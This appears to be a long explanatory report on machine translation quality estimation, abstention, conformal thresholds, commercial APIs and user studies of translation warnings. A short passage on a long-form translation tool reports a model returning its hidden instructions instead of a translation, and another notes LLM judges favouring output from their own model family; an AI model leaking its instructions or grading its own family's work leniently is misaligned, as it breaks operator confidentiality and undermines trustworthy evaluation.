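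Translating the output back into the original language can hide errors. A second system might well have turned the Kansas trooper's "buscar" (look for) back into "search", and the mistake would not have shown. The second system can also introduce errors. A good translation into Dinka may come back garbled because translation from Dinka is unreliable too.

AskQE (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) makes the comparison more specific. An LLM writes questions that the source answers, then answers them from the source and again from the back-translation, and a program compares the answers. For "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", a question could be "Can the patient drink alcohol while taking this medicine?" If the answer is "no" from the source and "yes" from the back-translation, the user learns that something is wrong and what it may be. The researchers developed the method on COVID-19 texts with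 planted errors, then tested it on real errors in biomedical translations, where it agreed with human ratings better than other QE methods. It still depends on the back-translation, and it can't find errors that no question covers.

### A language model as judge

An LLM judge receives instructions, the source and the translation, and returns whatever the developer asks for. In *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), the judge answers 1 or 0 to narrow questions, such as whether the translation wrongly leaves anything untranslated. Its instructions are to ignore names and brands. In *StalePO* (2026), the judge gives seven pass-or-fail verdicts, on matters from accuracy to company style. Models can favour output from their own model family, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge translations from a GPT model. They also had professional translators label 2,000 English–Hindi texts to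 check the verdicts.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) splits the evaluation into three prompts to GPT-4.1-mini. The accuracy prompt includes the source and the translation, the fluency prompt includes only the translation, and the consistency prompt includes the whole translated document so that the model can detect problems such as a name that changes partway through. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4. The score is the negative sum of the severities, so errors of severity 2, 1 and 3 give −6, and a translation counts as error-free only if it scores 0.

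The results show why someone has to check a judge against human opinion. In pilot runs, the model marked "um" and "uh" in transcribed speech as errors until the researchers told it not to. In the final rankings, machine translations corrected by people came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that the corrected texts may be more polished, or that the judge may rank translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the source. If the second explanation is right, a tool using this judge would withhold good translations for being too free.

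### What the competitions measured

The WMT competition also tests automatic evaluators. In 2025 it covered 16 language pairs, with long and deliberately difficult texts. The table, based on *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), gives averages for the 14 pairs that had human reference translations. The first column of figures shows how well an evaluator agreed with people about which translation systems were better. The second shows how well it agreed with them when comparing translations of the same text. In both columns, 1 means perfect agreement.

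| Evaluator | What it compares | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Translation and human reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| GEMBA-v2, an LLM judge | Source and translation | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| CometKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |

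GPT-4.1 was excellent at ranking whole systems, where errors in individual scores average out. Those errors matter more when a tool has to decide whether to show a single translation. For single texts, the older metric chrF did better than any evaluator that worked without a reference, but chrF needs a reference translation, which a tool in use doesn't have.

The last row is the most worrying for abstention. The organisers included Sentinel-cand as a control because it never receives the source, yet it slightly outscored GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi on single texts. This suggests that much of what evaluators get right depends on how well a translation reads, which doesn't help them detect a fluent hallucination. The test also compares only translations of the same text, while a tool that withholds the worst tenth of translations has to compare translations of different texts.

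The WMT (2026) competition added a task in which a program has to say whether a translation is free of errors, so that it can go out without human checks. A translation counts as error-free if human annotators gave it at least 85 points out of 100 and marked no errors. The organisers score entries by the correlation between the program's labels and the human ones. One baseline rejects every translation, and it earns no credit under this measure however many of the translations are faulty.

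For the entry described in *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for a score without having it list errors or reason first. Scoring the whole test set took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens. They had to turn scores into yes-or-no labels without knowing how strict the annotators would be, so they looked for a prompt whose results changed little when the threshold moved, even if another prompt did slightly better at its best threshold. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* gives the subtitle of the organisers' results overview as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That matters to offices that can't send confidential text to an outside service.

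### From a score to a promise

A hospital can't tell from a quality score of 0.81 how many bad translations will get through. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses translations people have already checked to set a threshold with a known error rate.

Suppose the hospital wants to catch 90% of seriously wrong translations. Professionals check machine translations until they have found 19 seriously wrong ones, and the hospital sorts these by their quality scores. The 18th from the bottom has a score of 0.81, so the tool withholds every translation that scores 0.81 or less. If the next seriously wrong translation comes from the same mix as the other 19, it is equally likely to land in any of 20 places in the ranking. Only in the top two does it score above 0.81, so its chance of getting through is 2 / 20, or 10%. In general, with n wrong translations and an accepted miss rate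 of α, the threshold is the score at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The score can be on any scale and need not be well calibrated. If it can't distinguish good translations from bad ones, the guarantee still holds, but the tool also withholds about 90% of the good translations. The 10% miss rate is an average over many possible sets of 19 seriously wrong translations, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. A stricter guarantee needs more data. To miss only 0.5%, the hospital needs at least 199 seriously wrong translations. If 5% of all translations are that bad, it has to check about 4,000 to find enough.

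The guarantee applies to the share of bad translations that the tool shows the user, not to the share of shown translations that are bad. The next table assumes that the tool shows 10% of the bad translations and 70% of the good ones.

| Per 1,000 translations | Well-supported language | Barely covered language |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 50 | 500 |
| Seriously wrong and shown | 5 | 50 |
| Good and shown | 665 | 350 |
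| Error rate among those shown | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Researchers have mostly used the method to put a margin of error around quality scores. In the version described in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023), a program takes translations that people have already scored, measures the gap between each predicted score and the human one, sorts the gaps and picks one of the largest. If the 18th smallest of 19 gaps is 12 points, a predicted score of 80 becomes a range from 68 to 92, which should contain the human score 90% of the time. The study found that most earlier methods gave ranges that were too narrow, and that this step corrected them. The corrected ranges still worked better for some language pairs and quality levels than for others, so the researchers calibrated each group separately.

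*Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) tested a related method on six language pairs. Its ranges contained the true score more often than those of a simple baseline, and they were narrower. Both measures matter because, as *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out, a method can always contain the true score by making its ranges as wide as possible (for example, 0 to 100).

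The method depends on new inputs resembling the checked ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new examples together would not change their statistics. Giovannotti confirmed that the method needs exchangeability to work well. A threshold based on Spanish discharge sheets therefore comes with no guarantee for Dinka discharge sheets or Spanish psychiatric notes.

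### Low-resource languages and unfamiliar texts

Lavie and colleagues list poor agreement with human judgments in low-resource languages among the evaluators' main weaknesses. A tool that uses one threshold for all languages also needs scores that are comparable between languages. *IndicQE-APE* (2026) tested trained evaluators and LLMs on nine language pairs, most of them with little data. CometKiwi-XL, a larger CometKiwi, was the best at ranking translations within a language, but its scores were the least comparable between languages of the three trained evaluators. It tended to score too high in the languages with the worst translations, so a tool with a single threshold would be most lenient in the languages that need the strictest checking.

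Part of the difference can come from the writing system. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (2026) traces a bias in COMET, an evaluator that also uses a human reference, to the way it splits different Indian scripts into tokens. The proposed correction makes scores comparable by assuming that translations are equally good in each script, which is reasonable within a single carefully matched dataset. But translations into low-resource languages are usually worse, so in a tool meant to withhold bad translations, the correction could remove real differences in quality from the scores.

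Old texts cause similar trouble even when the target is English. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that every evaluator it tested scored a real translation higher than an unrelated one or the same words in random order. But the evaluators often missed wrong tenses, wrong official titles and words translated in their modern sense instead of their ancient one. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports that Pali lacks the established test data that most quality estimation relies on.

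LLM judges may not do better. In Kim and colleagues' rankings for English into Ladin, a small language of the Italian Alps, the open model GPT OSS 120B came first and the human translation came 15th, although the model's average rank across languages was 18.4. It is more plausible that the judge can't recognise bad Ladin than that the model is unexpectedly good at it, because the models Burkert and colleagues tested mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences.

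Garland and Berger tried to prepare for this problem with Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 texts, treated half as correct, and damaged the other half with random punctuation errors, missing or added words, and pieces of English. General commercial models did better on this test than NorMistral, a model built for Norway's languages, but they warn that their prompt may have favoured the commercial models. Random damage is also much easier to spot than a fluent mistranslation. Garland and Berger couldn't tell in advance which of two versions would work better, so they entered both in the competition. One of them used a newer model for Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi.

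Combining several checks can narrow down the list of suspicious translations. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran three checks on 1,485 Sinhala–English translations from each of eight systems: a detector that flags individual words, the translating model's log-probability, and LaBSE similarity with a cut-off of 0.80. For OPUS-MT, the system with the most flags, the word detector flagged 433 translations, but all three checks flagged only 134 of those. Some of the other 299 may be false alarms.

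The more dependable remedy is to have speakers of the language check real translations, then use their verdicts to set a separate threshold for that language. This takes fewer checks when the translations are worse, because errors turn up sooner. If half of a system's Dinka translations are seriously wrong, finding 199 bad examples takes about 400 checks, a tenth of what the hospital needed at an error rate of 5%.

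## Building abstention and warnings into a translation tool

A translation tool that can decline to answer needs checks before and after the translation, and a choice of responses when a check fails. Every check also flags some good translations by mistake, so adding checks increases false alarms. If five independent checks each wrongly flag 2% of good translations, the tool stops about 10% of them (1 − 0.98⁵).

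### One request, step by step

Suppose a tenant photographs a six-paragraph letter from an Italian landlord and asks a translation tool for an English version. The tool's source language is still set to Spanish from the day before. A fold in the paper hides part of a deadline, so the text-recognition program returns "entro il ▒▒ aprile" ("by ▒▒ April").

The tool checks the input first. If the photo contains no text, it can stop without running the translation model. It should reject text that is mostly digits and symbols only in clear cases, because such text may be a parts list or a bank account number that the reader needs copied. The landlord's letter passes, and the tool records where the unreadable characters are.

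Next, a language identifier returns Italian, which conflicts with the Spanish setting. Six paragraphs are enough text for a reliable result, so the tool can switch to Italian, tell the tenant and offer a way to switch back. If the text were only a three-word menu item, the tool should ask before switching. The German translation company DeepL offers developers a language identifier that reports different reasons for failure separately. DeepL's *Detect Language* lists four results, and the last column below suggests what a tool could do with each.

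| Status | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| success | The identifier found one language with high confidence | Compare it with the user's setting |
| insufficient_confidence | No single language is likely enough | Ask the user to choose |
| unsupported_language | DeepL doesn't translate the language | Say so and stop |
| no_language_detected | The text doesn't look like any language | Return an empty result, or copy the text |

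Only "success" comes with a language code, so a program can't treat a weak guess as a firm one. DeepL warns that very short texts may get the second or fourth status. It also says the identifier detects only languages DeepL can translate, so it isn't clear how reliably text in other languages would get the third status. The service is in beta, and customers have to request access.

The tool now translates the letter and checks the result. Suppose the English has only five of the letter's six paragraphs. A paragraph count catches this, although it would also flag a translation that had joined two short paragraphs. The tool sends the letter to a second system, which returns all six paragraphs but gives the deadline as "30 April". A program that compares numbers finds a 30 in the English that isn't in the Italian. The same program could wrongly flag "14:30" translated as "2:30 p.m.", so it needs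 rules for times, dates and currencies.

Trying another system makes the tenant wait longer and shares the letter with a second company. The new system may also make the same mistake if it was trained on similar data.

Finally, the tool chooses a response by comparing the estimated risk with the threshold for this kind of text. It can release the five reliable paragraphs and mark the gap in the sixth as "by [illegible] April". It can also prompt the tenant to check the date on the paper letter, where it may be readable in better light. If most of the letter were doubtful, the tool would withhold the translation and give the reason.

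### Status codes and two road signs

When a translation tool abstains, its reason has to reach the user separately from the translation. In June 2008, someone photographed a sign on the expressway between Beijing and Taiyuan. The Chinese characters mean "dining hall", but the English reads "Translate server error" (Mair, *Honest but unhelpful*, 2008). The translation software probably failed and returned an error message in English, which the sign maker, who didn't know English, took for the translation (Revealing Errors, *Lost in Machine Translation*, 2008). Language Log's *Translate Server Error* (2014) reports other such signs, found through an image search.

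A few months later, the same thing happened in Swansea, Wales, without any translation software. According to Language Log's *Honest but unhelpful II* (2008), council staff emailed the English text of a road sign to a translator and passed the Welsh out-of-office reply to the sign painters. Under the English warning about heavy loads, the sign read, in Welsh, "I am not in the office at the moment," followed by a request to send in any work for translation.

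Both messages were true, but they reached people who expected a translation and, like most people who order one, couldn't read the language it would be in. An error message in Chinese would probably have prevented the first sign. In Swansea, a message in a language the reader knew may not have been enough. A local commenter on Language Log felt certain that the automatic reply had been in both Welsh and English. If so, whoever copied out the Welsh also had the explanation in English.

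A message in the user's language doesn't help when software passes translations on automatically. The tool should therefore return at least two fields, one for the status and one for the text. When it declines to translate, the status gives the reason and the text field stays empty. A sign-making program can then check that the status is "success" before printing.

Translation services already return codes for technical failures. Microsoft returns a six-digit code when a request fails, such as 400003 for a missing or invalid language setting and 400005 for missing or invalid text. DeepL tells developers that their programs should act on the status code and never on the wording of the message, which is meant for people and may change.

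These codes describe the request, not the quality of the translation. If an LLM translator replies that it can't translate Dinka, the request still counts as successful, and the refusal arrives in the text field like any translation. A developer could search for phrases such as "I cannot translate", but refusals vary in wording. The search would also block correct translations of texts that contain those phrases, just as a filter for out-of-office messages would block a correct translation of one.

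A better method is to have the model fill in a form with separate fields for status and text. The status field can have one code for a language the model can't translate and another for content it refuses to translate. GPT-4o's apology for not translating a Dinka text didn't make clear which of these was the reason. But the form only puts the message in the right place. A model that can't translate Dinka but fails to detect this will still enter "success".

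### A system that checks before it shows

*Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a working web tool built around such checks. The tool translates long texts, mostly informal and literary, by dividing them into chunks of several paragraphs and sending each chunk to an LLM from one of several providers. The translation appears on screen as the model generates it. This saves the reader a long wait, but bad output can appear before the tool has checked it.

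In one case, a model returned its hidden instructions instead of a translation, and the tool rejected the response only at the end, after the reader had seen the text. The tool now holds back the first 64 characters of each attempt and shows them only if it finds no markers from its own instructions and no large amounts of untranslated source text. On the recorded response that caused the problem, this delayed the first visible text by about 1.5 seconds and kept the instructions off the screen. A longer hold would catch problems that begin later but make the reader wait longer, and Yu doesn't claim that 64 is the best number.

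When the model finishes, the tool checks the whole output. It rejects output that is empty, that stopped at the length limit or that the provider's content filter cut off. It also searches again for instructions and untranslated text, and clears the current attempt from the screen if it finds either. The test for untranslated text varies by language to limit false alarms. A single name in Latin letters doesn't count as untranslated English, and for Japanese the test looks for kana, the syllabic characters that Chinese doesn't use.

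Yu added a test for omissions after a worse failure. A model reduced a chunk of 30 paragraphs to one fluent paragraph, which passed every existing check. The user retried several times, and each time the tool recorded the chunk as complete. The saved document had 600 paragraphs, 29 fewer than the source, which is the number lost when 30 paragraphs become one.

The omission test applies to sources with at least four blocks of text and 400 characters. It rejects an output only if both of these are true:

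- paragraphs in output / paragraphs in source < 0.70
- characters in output / characters in source < 0.15

Requiring both avoids false alarms when a model merges paragraphs or when the target language needs far fewer characters than the source. But it also lets large omissions through. For example, if a source has 30 paragraphs of equal length and translations in that language pair are about as long as their sources, an output with only four of the paragraphs has a length ratio of 4 / 30, or 0.13, and the tool rejects it. With five, the ratio is 0.17 and the tool accepts the output, although 25 paragraphs are missing. The landlord's letter with one missing paragraph would pass easily. Yu derived the limits from the incident and presents them as settings for this system, not as general standards.

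After a failure, the tool keeps whatever part of the translation it can still use. If the connection breaks after two paragraphs and half a sentence, it keeps the two paragraphs, discards the fragment and sends the rest of the source to the next model. An earlier version also kept single sentences without knowing which paragraph they belonged to. It sometimes matched them to the wrong part of the source and skipped a sentence without warning, so Yu restricted the practice. After a large omission, the tool keeps nothing, because the one surviving paragraph could come from anywhere in the chunk.

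The tool allows 240 seconds for a chunk and stops resuming after six consecutive failures without progress. It then tries another LLM, then an outside translation service if the operator has set one up, and finally an emergency service. It rejects output from the outside and emergency services unless they translate all the remaining text. It labels translations from these two services so readers can see that the text didn't come from the LLM they asked for.

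Yu considers a complete translation from a fallback service better than a silent gap, which is probably right for someone reading a novel. For a discharge sheet, a labelled gap could be the better choice, because the threshold rule may favour waiting for a human translator. The tool's label names the kind of system that produced the text, but doesn't show how likely the text is to be wrong. The tool doesn't estimate whether a complete, normal-looking translation is accurate, so it would accept Gemini's fluent Fulfulde errors.

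It also treats a content refusal as a failure and tries another model. That works when the provider reports the refusal, but Yu notes that an unreported refusal can look like ordinary text. The refusal could then end up in the translation, as the out-of-office reply did.

Yu published a simplified version of the program with 38 tests, all of which it passes. In a separate set of examples, the program correctly accepted or rejected 14 finished outputs and showed none of the 235 characters in four bad openings. In four interrupted translations, it kept 31 characters that a full restart would have discarded. Yu wrote all these examples to check the program's rules and didn't use a live translation service. The tests show that the program follows its rules, but they don't measure translation quality, how many real failures it would catch or how often it would reject a good translation.

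### Gaps, alternatives and questions

When the translation of one word is doubtful, a tool can leave that word in the source language and mark it, so that the reader can still use the rest of the text. For example, a menu item might become "Spaghetti with [guanciale]". The diner then knows that the dish is spaghetti and can ask the waiter about guanciale (cured pork cheek).

Services already offer ways to leave parts of a text untranslated, but not because the translation is uncertain. DeepL's *Translate text* describes an option that lets the sender tag passages the system should not translate. Since September 30, 2026, DeepL has also preserved placeholders such as {userName} in certain data files by default. To use the same mechanism for doubtful words, a tool would have to find them itself, and word-level detectors raise many false alarms. A page with bracketed warnings in every line is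 tiring to read, and people may start to ignore them.

A translation tool should withhold a whole sentence if a doubtful word could reverse its meaning. For example, if an unfamiliar word in brackets means "not" in a medicine warning, a reader who skips it gets the opposite advice.

Offering alternative translations works well when the source text has only a few clear readings. For "I am tired", a French translation can show "Je suis fatigué" for a man and "Je suis fatiguée" for a woman. Each further choice doubles the number of complete versions, so a letter with ten independent ambiguities of this kind has 1,024 possible translations. In longer texts, the tool has to show the options at each ambiguous word or ask the user which is right.

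In March 2025, DeepL introduced Clarify, a feature that asks the user questions about a translation, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). It works between English and German. According to DeepL's *Clarify*, the subjects of its questions include gender, idioms, numbers, dates and specialised terms. For example, translating an English text about a doctor into German often requires choosing between the male "Arzt" and the female "Ärztin", so Clarify can ask which is right.

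Asking the right number of questions is difficult. DeepL's *How we made Clarify* reports that testing revealed both unnecessary questions and missing ones. The software groups related questions so that a user translating a contract doesn't have to give the lawyer's gender repeatedly. The first prototype was also too slow, taking 20 seconds to produce its questions, while the released version takes about two. DeepL gives no figures for how many of Clarify's questions are unnecessary or how many ambiguities it misses.

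Asking the user a question helps most when the user wrote the text. Someone who wrote an email knows whether the doctor it mentions is a woman and whether 3/4 means 3 April or March 4. Someone reading a foreign email may not know, and needs both versions or a note. Questions also can't make up for a model's weakness in a language, because an English-speaking reader can't supply the meaning of a Dinka word that the model can't translate.

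### What commercial services return

DeepL's ordinary text service returns the translation and the detected source language. On request, it adds details such as the number of characters billed and the model used. The response has no field for confidence or quality, so a program receives good and poor translations in the same form.

On September 20, 2026, DeepL began testing a separate quality report for documents. The report lists suspected errors in each segment of the translation, with their position and severity, and scores the segment. DeepL's *About segment level score calculation* calls scores from 95 to 100 "excellent" and anything below 70 "poor". In November, DeepL extended a special code for segments that are too long for the checking model, which at least keeps unchecked segments from looking faultless.

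Besides critical, major and minor errors, the report has an "ambiguous" category for possible errors whose severity depends on missing context. DeepL recommends that an expert look at these, and the software leaves the translation unchanged. DeepL's *One model to translate, one model to evaluate* explains that a second model may detect that something is unclear, but without the missing context it could only replace one guess with another. According to the same page, setting the model to flag every possible error gives reviewers more to check, but if it flags only serious errors, they may miss the rest.

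This comes closer to an uncertainty signal than anything in the ordinary service, but only selected customers have access to it. It covers eight language pairs, all between major languages such as English, German and Japanese. It also doesn't stop a translation from going out. The customer's program has to request the report, wait for it and act on it. A hospital's program, for example, could hold back any discharge sheet with a critical error until a translator has seen it.

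Microsoft's error codes cover faulty requests and used-up quotas. Bansal and colleagues' tests found that Microsoft Translator did not offer barely covered languages such as Dinka, so users at least knew to look elsewhere. Google Translate did offer them and returned text, and the researchers reported no blank outputs or refusals.

### Training a model to hallucinate less

Checks and retries take time on every request. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) therefore used them to create training data, so that the model itself would hallucinate less. They had ALMA-7B-R, an LLM adapted for translation, translate 27 million English news sentences, each into Chinese, Czech, German, Icelandic or Russian.

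An automatic detector rated how closely each translation matched the meaning of its source and flagged 16,843 as hallucinations. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of a set of flagged Chinese translations and 87% of a set of flagged German ones. For each flagged sentence, the model produced 40 new translations. The researchers used LaBSE to pick the one closest in meaning to the source and kept it if it passed the detector. This produced 16,612 pairs, each with a good and a bad translation of the same sentence.

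The training then compares the two. In simplified form, with x for the source, g for the good translation and b for the bad one, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × log(P(g | x) / P(b | x))) − log P(g | x)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The first term gets smaller as the good translation becomes more probable relative to the bad one. The second gets smaller as the good translation becomes more probable, regardless of the bad one. Both are necessary. With the first term alone, the hallucination rate rose to 3.6%, almost entirely because of Russian. The rate probably rose because the model can reduce this term by making both translations less probable, as long as the bad one's probability falls more.

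The table shows averages for about half a million additional English sentences per language. The COMET scores, which measure general translation quality, come from separate test texts.

| Model | Hallucination rate | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 0.127% | 81.8 |
| After training on the pairs | 0.005% | 80.8 |
| After training on the pairs and general quality data | 0.005% | 81.6 |
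| Before the training, with detection and retries on every request | 0.002% | – |

The training reduced hallucinations by 96%, from about one in 800 translations to one in 20,000. General quality fell slightly, but most of the loss disappeared when the training also included ordinary pairs of better and worse translations. Detecting hallucinations and retrying during use worked a little better, but it requires running the detector on every translation.

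The effect carried over to French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data. Their average rate fell from 0.273% to 0.030%. The underlying model, Llama 2, was probably trained on some text in these major European languages, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for Dinka. All the tests were also from English, so they don't cover translation into English, where an English reader is most exposed to fluent errors.

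The measured reduction in hallucinations depends on the detector, which also selected the training data. With a lower cut-off, which counts milder mismatches as hallucinations, the reduction was 75% instead of 96%. Between 58% and 86% of the original hallucinations, depending on the language, contained repeated phrases, so much of the improvement may be in errors that readers would have noticed anyway.

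An input check couldn't have prevented these hallucinations. Of the 2,178 sentences in one test set that caused a hallucination in Chinese, at most 17 did so in any one of the other four languages. Quotation marks and web addresses made hallucinations more likely in Chinese but had no clear effect in German.

The method teaches the model to translate better but not to abstain, because the preferred response is always a translation. The researchers left out 231 sentences because the detector flagged even the chosen alternative. These would have been the most useful examples for teaching a model to abstain, with a "no translation" marker as the preferred response. In a language the model can barely translate, most sentences might fall into this group.

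### Training a model to abstain

Researchers have trained LLMs to say "I don't know", mostly with short factual questions. R-Tuning finds questions that the model gets wrong and trains it to express uncertainty about them. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. UCPO adjusts the rewards during training to keep the model from becoming too cautious.

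In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared all three with a simpler approach. They trained the model only to answer correctly, then used a separate confidence estimator to withhold its doubtful answers. The estimator was a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the model to predict whether the answer is right. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions, and set the probe's threshold so that both approaches answered the same share of questions. The table gives the average error rate among the answers. The share answered differs between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

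| Model trained to abstain | Its error rate | Original model with probe | Model trained for accuracy, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL did better than the original model with a probe, but mainly because its training had also improved its answers. Learning to abstain had made the model hardly any better at choosing which questions to skip. Of the answers TruthRL withheld, 84.3% were wrong, compared with 84.6% for the original model when it used a stronger confidence estimate based on whether repeated answers agreed in meaning.

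Control over coverage matters even more for a translation tool, because one that serves both diners and hospitals needs very different thresholds for each. TruthRL's coverage is fixed after training, and retraining it with a different reward for abstaining changed coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. With a separate estimator, the developer only has to change the threshold.

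Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reached a similar result with Qwen3-14B. They scored a correct answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, where t is the required confidence. Dividing these scores by 1 − t gives the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Twelve runs of reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain. A separately trained selector, which decides whether to show each answer, did better. Compared with using the model's own calibrated confidence on TriviaQA questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

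The researchers trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, but it failed on a second set of questions, NQ-Open. With a required confidence of 65%, only 54% of the answers it released were correct. Averaged over both thresholds they tested, the system scored worse than one that never answered.

Neither study tested translation. Calibrating a selector on Spanish and using it for Dinka is a much bigger shift than moving from one set of English trivia questions to another. Training data would also be harder to label. Terven and colleagues compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, but when they reviewed 62 answers marked wrong, 40 were right. A sentence has far more acceptable translations than a trivia question has answers, so a developer would have to rely on human judgments or a quality estimator. Estimators such as CometKiwi-XL tend to give scores that are too high in the languages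 with the worst translations, so a model trained on those scores could learn to translate confidently when it should abstain.

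## What people do with warnings about a translation

A good warning makes people reject more of the bad translations without rejecting more of the good ones. Experiments have to count both, because a warning that only makes people suspicious of every translation will also lead them to reject more bad ones. Since 2021, researchers have tested several kinds of warning on physicians, professional translators and people who can't read the target language.

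### Physicians and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two kinds of warning on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions into Chinese. The physicians said whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and how confident they were. They judged all the sentences first without help, then again with a warning. For 30 physicians, the warning was a label based on a quality estimator's score. The other 35 saw Google's translation of the Chinese back into English.

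Three bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. The error rate was far higher than usual because the researchers had chosen sentences likely to be mistranslated.

The main measure adds points for correct decisions and subtracts points for wrong ones, with larger amounts when the physician is more confident. The label raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6, while the back-translation hardly changed it (7.9 to 8.6). But physicians with the back-translation did better on inadequate translations, especially the most dangerous, while those with the label did better on adequate ones.

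The wording of the labels probably explains part of this. Both sentences with a high clinical risk got the middle of three labels, which included the phrase "retains most of the meaning of the source". A busy physician could easily take that as approval. For one of these sentences, which gave the doses of two antibiotics, only 53% of physicians who saw the label held the translation back, compared with 94% of those who saw the back-translation. For the other, about a surgeon draining the patient's knee, the figures were 37% and 91%. A sentence with a life-threatening error got the lowest label, and 80% of physicians who saw that label held the translation back, compared with 97% of those who saw the back-translation.

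The estimator also wrongly gave its top label, which means that a translation is consistent with the source, to two of the nine translations that carried a moderate to life-threatening risk. Physicians said they most wanted such a tool to give a yes-or-no verdict, explain where the errors were, and use error categories relevant to medicine. A verdict would be clearer than the middle label, but it would not correct the estimator's mistakes.

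All the physicians judged each sentence twice, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two warnings, since both groups had a second look.

### Four warnings for people who can't read Spanish

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked people to imagine sharing official COVID-19 advice with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. The 72 participants spoke English and knew little or no Spanish. They judged 20 Spanish translations, of which bilingual annotators considered half safe to share. The researchers had taken the examples from a collection with planted errors. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four warnings:

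- coloured highlights on Spanish words that a quality estimator marked as wrong
- a short note about the translation's quality, written by an LLM
- a back-translation
- a table of AskQE's questions with the answers from the source and the back-translation, in which a different colour marked mismatches

The table shows the percentage of correct decisions before and after the warning, calculated from the researchers' counts.

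| Warning | Good translations approved | Bad translations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 73% → 75% | 47% → 54% |
| Note from an LLM | 73% → 69% | 53% → 68% |
| Back-translation | 69% → 81% | 51% → 62% |
| Question table | 78% → 85% | 54% → 69% |

The highlights made little difference, and the overall gain was not statistically significant. They marked words that the participants couldn't read, and one participant called them useless without the meaning of those words. Participants also found the highlights the most tiring of the four.

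The note made people more suspicious in general, so they held back more bad translations but also a few more good ones. After reading it, they reversed 48 of the 226 decisions they had got right at first, compared with 26 of 216 for the back-translation. Even so, they rated the note 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as the back-translation and the question table. A developer who only asks users whether they like a warning could therefore pick one that misleads them.

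The back-translation and the question table improved decisions about both good and bad translations. Each group had 18 people, too few to show which of the two is better. Even with the question table, people approved nearly a third of the bad translations.

### Highlights for people who can use them

Professional translators can read the words a tool highlights, so highlights should help them more. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professionals, half working into Italian and half into Dutch, correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Six worked without highlights, and three groups of six each saw highlights from a different source: earlier editors' changes to the same text, the trained estimator XCOMET, or the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers also planted 13 critical errors, such as wrong numbers and a deleted negation.

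Editors without highlights fixed 44% of the planted errors, while those with highlights fixed 60% to 63%, depending on the source of the highlights. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 errors, but the editors who saw them left 40% uncorrected. One of the errors was a deleted negation, which three of the six editors without highlights restored. No group with highlights did better on it.

The results for other errors were mixed. The table gives the average number of major errors left in a sample of the edited texts.

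| Highlights | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 24 |
| Earlier editors' changes | 6 | 32 |
| XCOMET | 28 | 30 |
| Model's uncertainty | 42 | 18 |

The best source of highlights in Italian was the worst in Dutch, and vice versa. With only three editors per cell, the differences may reflect the editors more than the highlights. No type of highlight made editors consistently faster.

Most editors said the highlights didn't help them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results for planted errors suggest that the highlights did help. Several complained that the marked words often weren't mistakes, and one called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Highlights based on other professionals' corrections were hardly more popular, so editors might not like those from a more accurate detector either.

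Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, had participants give up part of their possible score if they reacted to a warning. The 45 participants heard French sentences and saw an English machine translation of each, which they could accept or replace with a professional one. A program then used the resulting English text to answer a question. A correct answer earned participants up to 12 points, minus a share for every sentence they had replaced, and a wrong answer lost them six points. The best strategy was to replace only the sentence whose error would lead to a wrong answer.

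| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Error highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

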